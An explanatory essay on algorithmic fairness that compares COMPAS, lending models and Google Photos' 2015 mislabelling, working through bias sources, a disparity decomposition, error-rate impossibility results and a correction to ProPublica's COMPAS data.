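# Do the fairness failures of COMPAS, lending and photo tagging share a common cause?

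## The three cases and the steps at which a prediction system can go wrong

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether software that classifies people, or predicts things about them, treats some groups worse than others. Three examples recur in it. COMPAS is a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Lenders use credit scores and related models to decide who gets a loan, and on what terms. Photo apps label pictures by their content, and in June 2015 one of them, Google Photos, labelled pictures of two Black people "gorillas". Commentators often cite the three in one breath as proof that machine learning is biased. (Machine learning means fitting a program to past examples instead of writing out its rules by hand.)

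The possible harm differs among the three cases. A defendant with a high score may wait for trial in jail. A borrower with a poor score pays more or gets no loan. The man whose photos Google labelled "gorillas" lost neither freedom nor money, but the label repeated a very old racist insult. The allegations are also not equally well established. Google admitted its error at once. The maker of COMPAS and its critics disagree about how to interpret the score's errors. New York's financial regulator investigated customers' complaints that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than men, but did not confirm them.

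### COMPAS

Northpointe, a private company that now trades as Equivant, developed COMPAS in the late 1990s. Its manual, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), describes COMPAS as an aid to placing offenders, supervising them and managing their cases. An assessment takes about an hour and requires an interview. It has 137 items, according to the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, a US Justice Department fact sheet. The items cover criminal history and the current charge, as well as work, schooling, friends, family and attitudes.

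The software turns the answers into scores on many scales. The dispute centres on the general recidivism scale, which draws mainly on prior criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. Northpointe built it to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. Each score runs from 1 to 10 and ranks the person against a comparison group rather than giving a probability. A 4 means that 60 per cent of the group looks riskier and 30 per cent looks less risky. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

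The best-known accusation of bias comes from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which the US investigative newsroom ProPublica published in May 2016. Its reporters obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked court records for new arrests. Officials there mainly use the scores to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The reporters found that Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to have a medium or high score. Northpointe rejected the analysis.

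### Lending

The lending case covers several kinds of system rather than a single incident. The most familiar is the credit score, a number that sums up how likely someone is to repay. In the United States, Fair Isaac produces FICO scores, the three major credit reporting agencies produce VantageScore, and some lenders compute their own, as the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) explains. Credit scores are based on a person's credit record, which includes debts, balances, accounts, late payments and recent applications for credit. Mortgage underwriting, the decision whether to grant a home loan and at what price, combines such scores with facts like income and assets.

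According to the same report, women and racial minorities in the United States still generally qualify for less credit than white men and pay more for it. Models are only one possible reason. In 2012 Wells Fargo settled with the federal government after an investigation showed that the bank had steered Black and Latino borrowers into subprime mortgages while offering prime loans to similarly qualified white borrowers. Because the borrowers were so similar, a mistaken forecast of who would repay is a poor explanation for the different loans they were offered.

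The Apple Card made algorithms in lending a public issue. Apple and Goldman Sachs launched it in August 2019, and Goldman Sachs set the credit policy and decided on applications. That November the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns and, as Banking Dive reported, she had the higher credit score. A co-founder of Apple described a similar gap between himself and his wife. Hansson said, "It's not a gender-discrimination intent but it is a gender-discrimination outcome." Lawyers call such a claim disparate impact, meaning that a neutral practice harms a protected group disproportionately and lacks sufficient justification. Disparate treatment is the deliberate use of a forbidden characteristic such as sex. The New York State Department of Financial Services looked for both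 in the records of nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found evidence of neither, though it faulted the bank's customer service and how it explained its decisions.

### Photo tagging

Google released Photos as a stand-alone app in May 2015. The app labels a user's pictures and groups them by label, so that people can find every photo of a dog, for example. On Sunday 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer in New York, was scrolling through his photos, according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). The app had put a set of his selfies with a friend, who is also Black, under "gorillas". Most of the other labels were right. The screenshot he posted had correct albums for airplanes, skyscrapers, bikes, cars and a graduation, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*.

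The BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* reports that a Google executive, Yonatan Zunger, told Alciné this was "100% not OK", and that a spokeswoman said the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry". Google then stopped the app from labelling anything a gorilla. Eight years later, The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) reported that a search for gorillas still returned nothing from a test collection that contained them. Two former Google employees attributed the original error to a shortage of Black people in the system's training photos, which is one of several explanations.

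### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and two colleagues proposed a distinction that separates the gorilla label from the other two cases. A harm of allocation occurs when members of a group unfairly lose access to an opportunity or a resource. A harm of representation occurs when a system's output affects what people believe about a group, and therefore the group's standing in society. Detention and loan refusals are harms of allocation. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) class the gorilla label as a harm of representation that demeans a group, because likening Black people to gorillas has long served to dehumanise them. In their account, such a harm affects every member of the group, including people who never use the app.

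The two kinds of harm need different measures. Crawford, in a 2017 lecture of which Packt Hub published notes, described harms of allocation as immediate and easy to quantify, and harms of representation as slow and diffuse. If a court wrongly detains some defendants, for example, one can compare the share wrongly detained in each group. Most mathematical definitions of fairness compare rates in this way, and *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) points out that they therefore deal with harms of allocation. An error rate is a poor measure of the harm done by the gorilla label. Margaret Mitchell, a co-founder of Google's Ethical AI group who worked with the Photos team after the incident, told The New York Times that with billions of users even a one-in-a-billion glitch will surface, and that a single mistake can have "massive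 social ramifications".

The line between allocative and representational harm is not sharp. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a search engine that shows advertisements about criminal records more often when someone searches for an African American name. The advertisements spread a stereotype even if nobody acts on them, and if they lead to discrimination against a loan applicant, they also cause allocative harm. *Back to the Communities* (2025) uses five categories, including quality-of-service harm, which occurs when developers optimise a system for one group and it performs poorly for others. A photo tagger that missed dark-skinned faces more often would cause this kind of harm without insulting anyone, while Google's error arguably caused both quality-of-service and representational harm. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues,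 2025), which studies systems that generate text, separates what a system does from its effect on people and treats the effect as the harm. If the same holds for photo labels, a count of offensive labels measures what the system did but not how much harm followed.

### The steps of a prediction system

Suresh and Guttag argue that "biased data", a common explanation for these cases, covers too many different faults to help anyone fix one. They illustrate this with two imaginary engineers. One builds a smile detector and notices that it misses more smiles on women. She adds many more pictures of women, and the results for women improve. Her colleague builds a model to predict which job candidates are suitable. It rates women as suitable much less often than men, so he also adds many more records of women, but nothing changes. His model had learned from ratings that people gave to candidates,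 and the new records repeated the fault in those ratings because they came from the same source.

A prediction system's faults can come from the training data, the input records, the target variable, the fitting of the model or the use of its output. The hiring model is a convenient example to follow from start to finish.

No database records whether a person is "suitable", so the firm has to choose an outcome that is recorded, such as a manager's rating after a year or whether the person stayed. The outcome a model learns to predict is called the target variable. The lecture slides *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016) stress that the right choice is often not obvious and that whoever builds the model has to make it. A group is disadvantaged at this step if the outcome counts against its members for reasons unrelated to the job. For example, "two years without a break" penalizes anyone who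 takes parental leave.

Next the firm collects two sets of records. The files of past employees, with their outcomes, are the training data, and each new applicant's file is the input for the model's prediction. If few women have worked at the firm, the model has too few examples to learn that group well, a fault called under-representation. Even when the training data are ample, an applicant's own file can be uninformative. The equivalent in lending is the thin file, a credit record with so few accounts or payments that it contains little information about the borrower.

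Another gap arises because the firm has ratings only for people it hired. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when outcomes exist only for people who received one of the possible decisions. Northpointe's scale for pretrial release is an example. According to a Stanford Law School factsheet (2019), the scale was trained on 2,831 felony defendants from a study of people released before trial in Kent County, Michigan. Nobody could observe what detained defendants would have done if released. This harms a group if the members a court releases, or a firm hires, are a misleading guide to the rest of the group.

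Each training record then needs a label, which is the value of the target variable for that person. Here, managers supply the labels. If they rate women lower than men for the same work, the data contain label bias, meaning that the gap between the recorded outcome and the outcome people care about is larger for one group than for another. Label bias can also arise without prejudice. If a factory watches some workers more closely, it will record more of their mistakes, even if everyone makes the same number. Arrest records may have the same problem when they are used to measure crime.

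Perfect labels would not resolve every fairness question, since groups may differ in the true outcome before anyone builds a model, often because of earlier discrimination. Such a gap is called a structural difference. Suresh and Guttag note that women ran 5 per cent of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5 per cent women would have been accurate, though not necessarily acceptable.

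Fitting the model means finding the function f that minimises the average of L(f(x), y) over the training records, where x stands for the inputs, y for the outcome and L for the penalty for a wrong prediction. The average gives every record the same weight, so a small group has little effect on it. Suppose women make up 5 per cent of the records, and the model errs on 2 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women. The overall error is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.9 per cent, which looks low. Halving the error for women would lower the total by half a percentage point, but so would cutting the error for men from 2 per cent to about 1.5, and the fitting procedure counts the two improvements equally. A single formula also predicts poorly when an input means different things in different groups. The blood marker HbA1c, which doctors use to monitor diabetes, differs in complex ways across ethnic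 groups and between the sexes, so a single model of diabetes complications may not fit any group well.

The resulting formula can be quite simple. Northpointe's score for violent recidivism is a weighted sum of five characteristics: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of non-compliance, and problems with work or schooling. Age has a large effect. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* describes a hypothetical man of 51 with several past arrests for violence, the first at 33, who scores only 3 out of 10. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, he would score 8. The weights are the same for everyone, so if police arrest young people in one group earlier than those in another for the same conduct, the formula gives the first group higher scores.

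A model of this kind produces a number, and someone has to choose a cut-off. The hiring firm might interview the top fifth. With a risk score, a low cut-off wrongly flags more people, and a high one misses more people who go on to reoffend. A COMPAS score is a rank within a comparison group that the agency selects, and Northpointe's manual warns that a low rank among unusually violent offenders need not mean low risk. A cut-off hurts a group if many of its members fall just on the wrong side, or if whoever chose it had a different population in mind.

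The last step is deployment, which covers everything between the model's output and its effect on a person: the cut-off, human decisions, display, explanation and appeal. For example, a recruiter reads the list or a judge reads the score. Northpointe expects staff to disagree with the computer in about 10 per cent of cases and encourages them to override it. If they override it more readily in favour of one group, they create a disparity that inspecting the formula would not reveal. Google Photos showed its labels directly to users without a person checking them first.

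### The basic measures

A few measures describe how a system's errors are distributed across groups. In an example with invented numbers, a system rates each person in two groups of 100 people as "high" or "low", and "high" counts as a flag.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high (flagged) | 50 | 25 |
| Rated high, and had the outcome | 30 | 15 |
| Rated low | 50 | 75 |
| Rated low, and had the outcome | 10 | 15 |
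| Base rate | 40 of 100 = 40% | 30 of 100 = 30% |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60 = 33% | 10 of 70 = 14% |
| False negative rate | 10 of 40 = 25% | 15 of 30 = 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 30 of 50 = 60% | 15 of 25 = 60% |

The base rate is the share of a group with the recorded outcome, such as rearrest or default. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flagged. In group A, the system flagged 20 of the 60 people without the outcome, so the false positive rate is one third. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system did not flag. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who had the outcome.

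Calibration concerns every level of the score, not only the flag. A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group. A University of Toronto course page has the motto "A 7 out of 10 is a 7 out of 10". The invented system is calibrated because, in both groups, 60 per cent of the people it rates high and 20 per cent of those it rates low have the outcome.

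So a flag is equally informative about members of both groups. Yet among people who will never have the outcome, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B, and the system misses half of the people in group B who do have it. Most of this is not visible in the overall accuracy, which is 70 per cent in group A and 75 per cent in group B. The system looks even-handed from the last row of the table but not from the false positive rates, and both sets of figures are correct.

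The table assumes that everyone's outcome is known, which is seldom true in practice. Comparing false positive rates in detention decisions requires knowing who would have stayed out of trouble if released, which may be hard to determine, according to Carnegie Mellon University lecture notes. In lending, a false positive is an applicant who was refused a loan but would have repaid it, and the bank never finds out. The base rates count recorded outcomes, so the gap between 40 and 30 per cent could reflect a structural difference or label bias, and the table would look the same either way.

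## How to divide a disparity among its sources

A gap between two groups can have several sources at once, so it helps to divide it among them. Economists often do this with gaps in hiring or pay. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) does it for software that ranks candidates, with the algebra in a short appendix. Most of the paper concerns American discrimination law. Its main claim is that a court should find it easier to trace a disparity to its source when an algorithm did the ranking than when a person did, because people may hide their reasons or not know them.

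### The identity

Kleinberg and colleagues imagine candidates from two groups, one advantaged and one disadvantaged. The symbol x stands for a complete description of a candidate. A fraction p(x) of the advantaged group and a fraction q(x) of the disadvantaged group fit the description x. For any quantity v that depends on x, D(v) is the average of v in the advantaged group minus its average in the disadvantaged group:

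D(v) = Σ [p(x) − q(x)] v(x), where the sum runs over all possible descriptions.

In the hiring example, the quantities of interest are these:

- f(x) is the true outcome, such as how productive the candidate would really be.
- g(x) is the recorded outcome, which serves as the target variable, such as a manager's rating.
- r(x) is the part of the description that the firm has on file. The best rule for predicting the recorded outcome from the file is h, so h(r(x)), or h∘r for short, is the best score that the file allows.
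- t is the rule that the firm actually gets when it fits a model to its limited training data. The candidate's score is t(r(x)), or t∘r.

The gap in scores is then

D(t∘r) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h∘r) − D(g)] + [D(t∘r) − D(h∘r)].

Everything on the right cancels except D(t∘r), so the two sides are equal. The four parts are the structural difference, the choice of outcome, the choice of inputs and the training procedure. With invented gaps between men and women, in rating points, the split looks like this:

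| Quantity | Gap | Part of the disparity | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| True productivity, f | 2 | Structural difference | 2 |
| Manager's rating, g | 5 | Choice of outcome | 3 |
| Best score from the file, h∘r | 6 | Choice of inputs | 1 |
| Actual score, t∘r | 7 | Training procedure | 1 |

Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the structural difference with schools. If one group's schools have fewer resources, its members may submit weaker college applications on average, and an accurate model will reproduce that gap.

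The 3 points from the choice of outcome are label bias. D(g) − D(f) equals D(g − f), the difference between the groups in how far the record departs from the truth. If managers rated everyone 5 points too low, this part would be zero. It is 3 because they underrate women by 3 points more than they underrate men.

The choice of outcome can considerably change the size of a disparity. Kleinberg and colleagues used the records of 4,274 white and 469 Black students at American colleges. In this sample, 82.2 per cent of the white students and 69.5 per cent of the Black students had a grade average of at least 2.75, a gap of 12.7 points. For an average of at least 3.25, the shares were 48.4 and 31.1 per cent, a gap of 17.3 points. A college building a model to predict "success" could use either threshold, and would start with a gap over a third larger if it chose the higher one.

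One algorithm widely used in American health care was meant to direct the sickest patients to extra help with coordinating their care, but it predicted what patients would cost. In *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) discuss an earlier study of the algorithm and attribute the large racial disparities in enrolment to the choice to predict cost.

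A model can widen a gap because it lacks useful inputs. If a firm knows which high school its applicants attended but not how they did there, it cannot identify strong students from poor schools. Because American high schools remain segregated by race, this omission may lower the ranking of minority applicants. Leaving out race itself can also do harm. Suppose teachers write weaker letters of recommendation for Black students than the students' work deserves. Only a model that includes race can correct for this, by using the fact that Black students do better at college than their letters suggest. In the student records, Kleinberg and colleagues found that including race would let a college admit substantially more Black students at any given level of later grades.

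The last point in the table arises because the firm has to estimate its rule from past employees. The estimate can be poor for women if the sample includes too few of them or is distorted. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires only women who interviewed badly. The file does not include interviews, so a model trained on how these women performed will underrate the women who apply later. A developer may also fit the model badly, which an outsider with the same data could discover by fitting a better one.

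Kleinberg and colleagues conclude from the identity that bias in a ranking can enter only through the outcome, the inputs or the training procedure, and that any remaining disparity is structural. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the identity adds and subtracts the same quantities, so it holds for any numbers and could include more or fewer stages. Rambachan and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier paper, use only three parts: differences in base rates, in measurement error and in estimation error. Estimation error combines inputs and training, so they would attribute 2 of the 7 points to base rates, 3 to measurement error and 2 to estimation error. They add that changes to an algorithm can reduce only measurement error and estimation error, while a difference in base rates calls for policies that change the circumstances behind it.

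### From scores to decisions

The identity ends with a score, and a cut-off or a human decision then determines whether the applicant gets an interview. This step cannot simply become a fifth part of the sum, because the gap in scores is measured in rating points and the gap in interviews is measured in percentages of people.

Suppose the men in the example average 61 points and the women 54, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If the firm sets the cut-off for an interview at 60 points, it will interview 54 per cent of the men and 27 per cent of the women. With a cut-off of 70 it will interview 18 and 5 per cent, so a man is more than three times as likely as a woman to get an interview. With a cut-off of 40 the figures are 98 and 92 per cent. The gap in average scores is 7 points in all three cases.

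If a score is a probability, it is on the same scale as a decision coded as 1 or 0. *Mind the Gap* (2024) defines the margin complement as the decision minus the score. With a cut-off of 0.5, someone with a score of 0.51 gets a decision of 1 and a margin complement of 0.49, while someone with a score of 0.49 gets a decision of 0 and a margin complement of −0.49. A difference of 0.02 in their scores becomes a difference of 1 in their decisions. The gap in decisions between two groups is the gap in their scores plus the gap in their margin complements, so the margin complements can enlarge or shrink a disparity.

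An experiment with image tagging suggests how large this effect can be. A model amplifies bias when its predictions link a group to an object more strongly than the data do. For example, 70 per cent of the pictures with a keyboard also contained a man, but when a model predicted a keyboard, it also predicted a man 83 per cent of the time. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) reports that changing only the cut-offs reduced an overall measure of bias amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, which beat a remedy that other researchers had designed for the purpose. The paper also criticises the measure, which in one test rated a model as reducing bias even though the model associated ovens with women. The experiment is therefore good evidence that cut-offs can change a measured disparity, but weaker evidence that the tags became fairer.

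Human decisions are harder to write down than cut-offs. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, represent them as a function of the model's prediction, the case and any outside information. If a recruiter invites all the men above the cut-off of 60 but only half the women above it, the interview rates become 54 per cent for men and 14 per cent for women, although the model is the same. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that such overrides are at least visible when an organisation keeps both the scores and the decisions.

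### Where the split breaks down

The firm in the example can calculate the 5-point gap in ratings and the 7-point gap in scores from its own files, but not the 2-point gap in true productivity. So it does not know how much of the 5-point gap is structural and how much comes from its managers.

People may also disagree about what f should be. Predicting cost looks like a mistake if the health-care algorithm was meant to find sick patients. But Rambachan and colleagues note that cost may have been the right outcome for hospitals and insurers, and the wrong one only for society. If so, the choice of outcome added nothing to the disparity from the hospitals' point of view. A hostile workplace raises the same problem. When women produce less at a firm because their colleagues treat them badly, the shortfall is structural if f means output at this firm, but a fault in the record if f means what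 they would produce at a decent firm.

Sources of a disparity can also offset each other. Rambachan and colleagues describe judges who are less willing to release Black defendants than white defendants of equal risk. The Black defendants they release are therefore less risky on average than the white defendants they release, and a model trained on released defendants will give Black defendants lower risk scores. (The threatened manager had the opposite effect on the hiring model, because he chose weak female candidates instead of demanding better ones.) If arrest records also overstated the risk of Black defendants, the two faults could cancel out, and the gap in scores would appear unbiased.

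Missing information can produce a useless kind of equality. If the firm had no file on anyone, every applicant would get the same score. D(h∘r) would be zero, and the choice of inputs would contribute −5 points.

The identity also uses only group averages, so it doesn't depend on who gets which score. If the firm swapped the scores of its best and worst female applicants, the gap would still be 7 points. The identity doesn't account for gaps in error rates either, which are the main complaint about COMPAS. According to *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021), uncertainty is enough to cause such gaps when groups have different averages. Members of the group with lower average repayment are less likely to get a loan than equally reliable members of the other group, and withholding data from the model can make this worse. Gaps in accuracy need a separate calculation. *Understanding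 and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression* (Chi, Tian and colleagues, 2021) traces them to how much the groups' outcomes differ and how differently the model represents people from the two groups who have the same outcome.

The most awkward problem is that the shares depend on the order in which we replace the parts. Suppose that men and women are equally productive, but managers take 10 points off the rating of anyone who has had a career break. If 60 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men have had one, women lose 6 points on average and men lose 1, so the gap in ratings is 5 points. The model can reproduce this gap only if the file lists career breaks or something related to them.

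We can now start with a fair system, which predicts true productivity from a file without career breaks. Adding the breaks changes nothing, because they do not predict true productivity. Switching to predicting managers' ratings then opens a gap of 5 points, so the choice of outcome seems responsible for all of it. If the firm switches to the ratings first, the gap opens only when the breaks are added, so the inputs seem responsible for all of it. Neither order is more correct. By convention, the identity changes the outcome before the inputs.

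### How much of the truth is visible in each case

For the gorilla label, f is 1 if a picture shows a gorilla and 0 if it does not. It is 0 for every picture of people, whatever their skin colour, as anyone can check by looking. The structural difference, D(f), is therefore zero, so the error must have arisen somewhere in making or using the system, although this does not show where. The average gap is a poor guide here because the error is so rare that D(t∘r) is also close to zero.

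In lending, f is whether an applicant would repay. Lenders observe repayment only for approved borrowers, a problem called selective labels, so one can check predictions only for that group and must estimate the structural difference among all applicants.

For COMPAS, f is whether a defendant would commit another offence if free. Nobody has a complete record of offences, and Suresh and Guttag argue that arrests are a skewed substitute, because police watch minority communities more closely and so the same amount of crime leads to more arrests there. The Coleridge Initiative's textbook chapter *Bias and Fairness* points out the further problem of selective labels, which arises because detained defendants have no chance to be rearrested. Releasing everyone would fill in the missing rearrests, but offences without an arrest would still be missing. If rearrest rates differ by 10 points, the true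 difference in offending might be 10 points, 4 or none, and more rearrest data of the same kind would not help to determine which.

The three accusations need different kinds of proof. One screenshot was enough to show that Google's photo tagging system had made a mistake, but showing that COMPAS is biased requires more than one defendant's record. Even a large set of records leaves open how much of the gap between groups reflects a real difference between them.

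### Two lists of sources

Other researchers list the possible sources of a disparity without trying to measure their shares. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, an article on American employment law, Barocas and Selbst (2014; final version 2016) go through the steps of building a model. An employer can put a group at a disadvantage when it defines the target variable, labels or collects training data, or selects inputs. An input that helps the prediction may also be a proxy for membership of a group. A prejudiced employer can do any of this on purpose and use the model to hide it, which Barocas and Selbst call masking.

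Suresh and Guttag divide the sources of harm into seven categories. Historical bias can cause harm even when the data describe the world accurately. Representation bias is the under-representation of some groups in the data. Measurement bias comes from poor proxies for the outcome or the inputs. Aggregation bias comes from using one formula for groups that need different ones. Their example is tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago, in which a phrase that sounds aggressive may be a quotation from a local rapper. Learning bias, which was not in their 2019 version, comes from choices made in fitting the model. For instance, compressing a model to save space may preserve its performance on common cases at the expense of rare ones. Evaluation bias comes from testing a model on people unlike its users. Deployment bias comes from using a model for something other than its intended purpose,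 such as using a score that predicts reoffending to set the length of a prison sentence.

The lists match the parts of the identity fairly well:

| Part of the disparity | Barocas and Selbst | Suresh and Guttag |
|---|---|---|
| Structural difference | Proxies | Historical bias |
| Choice of outcome | Target variable, labelling | Measurement bias |
| Choice of inputs | Selection of inputs | Measurement bias |
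| Training procedure | Collection of training data | Representation, aggregation and learning bias |
| Not in the identity | Masking | Evaluation and deployment bias |

The main difference is that Barocas and Selbst concentrate on how an employer builds a model, while Suresh and Guttag also include how people test and use it. Evaluation bias is an odd item on the list because a bad test lets a gap in the model go unnoticed rather than creating it. A bad test also encourages developers to build similar models.

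Neither list is meant to show how much each source contributed. Suresh and Guttag allow their categories to overlap and use criminal risk scores such as COMPAS to illustrate both measurement bias and deployment bias, but their classification doesn't show which of the two did more harm.

Researchers also disagree about how easy it is to identify the sources of a disparity. Barocas and Selbst think the source of unintended discrimination can be unusually hard to identify, or to explain to a court. Kleinberg and colleagues think algorithms make the task easier, but only if the law requires firms to store their training data and other records and open them to examination. Outsiders seldom have such access. ProPublica, for example, worked from COMPAS scores and court records.

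### The intervention test

A part of a system is a cause of a disparity if changing that part alone would have removed much of the disparity. In Suresh and Guttag's example of two engineers, adding data on women helped a smile detector but not a hiring model, so under-representation was a cause only of the smile detector's errors.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest similar comparisons for use in court. They ask how large the hiring gap would have been if the firm had predicted another outcome for which it has data, which inputs other firms in the industry collect, and whether the training sample resembles the firm's past applicants. Someone can test the first directly by training a model to predict the other outcome. The other two comparisons can show that a firm made an unusual choice, but not that the choice affected the gap.

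Unlike the identity, the test does not produce shares that add up. In the career-break example, correcting the ratings would remove the whole gap, and so would deleting the breaks from the file, as long as nothing else in it revealed them. The outcome and the inputs are therefore both causes, and there is no need to decide which came first. A single correction can instead have no effect. Suppose the recruiter also rejects everyone who has had a career break. Correcting the ratings alone will not get these applicants an interview, and neither will replacing the recruiter alone if their scores are still below the cut-off. When either fault is enough to exclude the applicants, the effect of each appears only if both are corrected.

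The analyst must also specify which disparity is at issue, since a change that narrows the gap in average scores may leave the error rates unchanged. The altered system must still do its job, because switching a system off removes every disparity in its output. When Google blocked the gorilla label, the insulting labels stopped, but the app could no longer find gorillas either, so the fix is poor evidence about why the mistake occurred.

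A clean version of the test is mostly impossible for the three cases. An outsider cannot retrain the 2015 photo tagger with more pictures of Black people, and nobody can rerun two years of arrests in Broward County under different policing. The next best evidence comes from experiments on similar systems and from recalculating results with public data. Even a plausible mechanism by which a part could have caused the disparity is weaker evidence than either.

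## Why COMPAS made different errors for Black and white defendants

Most of the public argument about COMPAS is based on one set of records from Broward County. The sheriff's office gave ProPublica the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial and matched them, by name and date of birth, to criminal records up to 1 April 2016. They checked 400 of these matches and found errors in just under 4 per cent. They counted a person as a recidivist if police booked them into jail for a new offence within two years. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count.

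To compare errors, the reporters used the 7,214 people who, they thought, had two full years of records. They treated a medium or high score, meaning 5 or more, as a flag, because Northpointe's manual says that supervising agencies take more interest in such scores than in low ones. The results for Black and white defendants were as follows:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
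| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants still have a higher false positive rate under a stricter cut-off. If only scores of 8 or more are flagged, the rates fall to 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants, a smaller gap in percentage points but a larger ratio. On the separate COMPAS score for violent crime, the rates are 38 and 18 per cent.

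### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe replied that false positive and false negative rates were flawed measures of fairness, according to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018). The company preferred to compare how often the score's predictions came true in each group. In the same data, 63 per cent of the Black defendants whom COMPAS flagged and 59 per cent of the white defendants it flagged were arrested again, so a flag was about equally informative for both groups. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias.

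The two sides counted the same mistakes but divided them by different totals. The 805 Black defendants whom COMPAS wrongly flagged are 45 per cent of the 1,795 with no new arrest, but 37 per cent of the 2,174 whom it flagged. For white defendants, the corresponding shares are 23 and 41 per cent. A judge deciding how far to trust a score needs the share of flagged defendants who had no new arrest, while the share of defendants with no new arrest who were flagged matters more to someone who will not be arrested again.

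Northpointe's equality was only approximate. Among those with low scores, 35 per cent of Black defendants and 29 per cent of white defendants were arrested again, so a low score was somewhat less reliable for Black defendants.

### Why the error rates could not all be equal

A short calculation connects the two sets of figures. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p has the outcome, here a new arrest. The score flags a share 1 − FNR of these pN people, where FNR is the false negative rate, so it makes pN(1 − FNR) correct flags. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

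FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Chouldechova (2016) published this relation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. It holds for any such table, including ProPublica's. For Black defendants the three factors are 1.059, 0.588 and 0.720, which multiply to 45 per cent. For white defendants they are 0.649, 0.691 and 0.523, which multiply to 23 per cent.

Suppose a score had the same positive predictive value (0.60) and false negative rate (0.35) for both groups, and only their base rates differed, at 0.51 and 0.39. Its false positive rates would then be 45 and 28 per cent. This gap is 17 points, compared with the 21 points that ProPublica found. But we can't infer from this how much of the real gap came from base rates, because the real false negative rates were far from equal.

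If the false positive rate were instead 35 per cent in both groups, with the base rates and positive predictive value unchanged, the score would miss 50 per cent of the Black defendants who are later rearrested but only 18 per cent of the white ones. The false positive and false negative rates can both be equal across the groups only if the predictive values differ, the base rates are equal, or the score never flags anyone wrongly.

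Chouldechova's argument has a small gap. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that a calibrated score can have different positive predictive values in two groups once someone applies a cut-off, whereas she says the values are the same. Suppose that, in both groups, half of the people who score 5 and 80 per cent of those who score 9 have the outcome. If the flagged people in one group mostly score 9 and those in the other mostly score 5, a flag is right more often in the first group.

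In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a companion result that doesn't require a cut-off. They consider scores that are probabilities and set three conditions. The scores must be calibrated within each group, people with the outcome must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people without it. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

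If a score is calibrated, the average score in a group equals the group's base rate, p. If a is the average score among people without the outcome and b is the average among people with it, then p = (1 − p)a + pb, which rearranges to a = [p/(1 − p)](1 − b). When two groups have the same a and b but different base rates, the equation can hold for both only if a is 0 and b is 1, which is perfect prediction. When the base rates are equal, giving everyone the score p meets all three conditions (calibration, equal a and equal b), but it doesn't distinguish between people. A score can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates the risks by hand.

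### The mistake in ProPublica's file

The base rates of 51 and 39 per cent are too high, as Barenstein (2019) explains in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. The criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have two years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly dropped these people if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they had one. This wrongly left 998 recidivists in the data. Without them, the overall base rate falls from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent.

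| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

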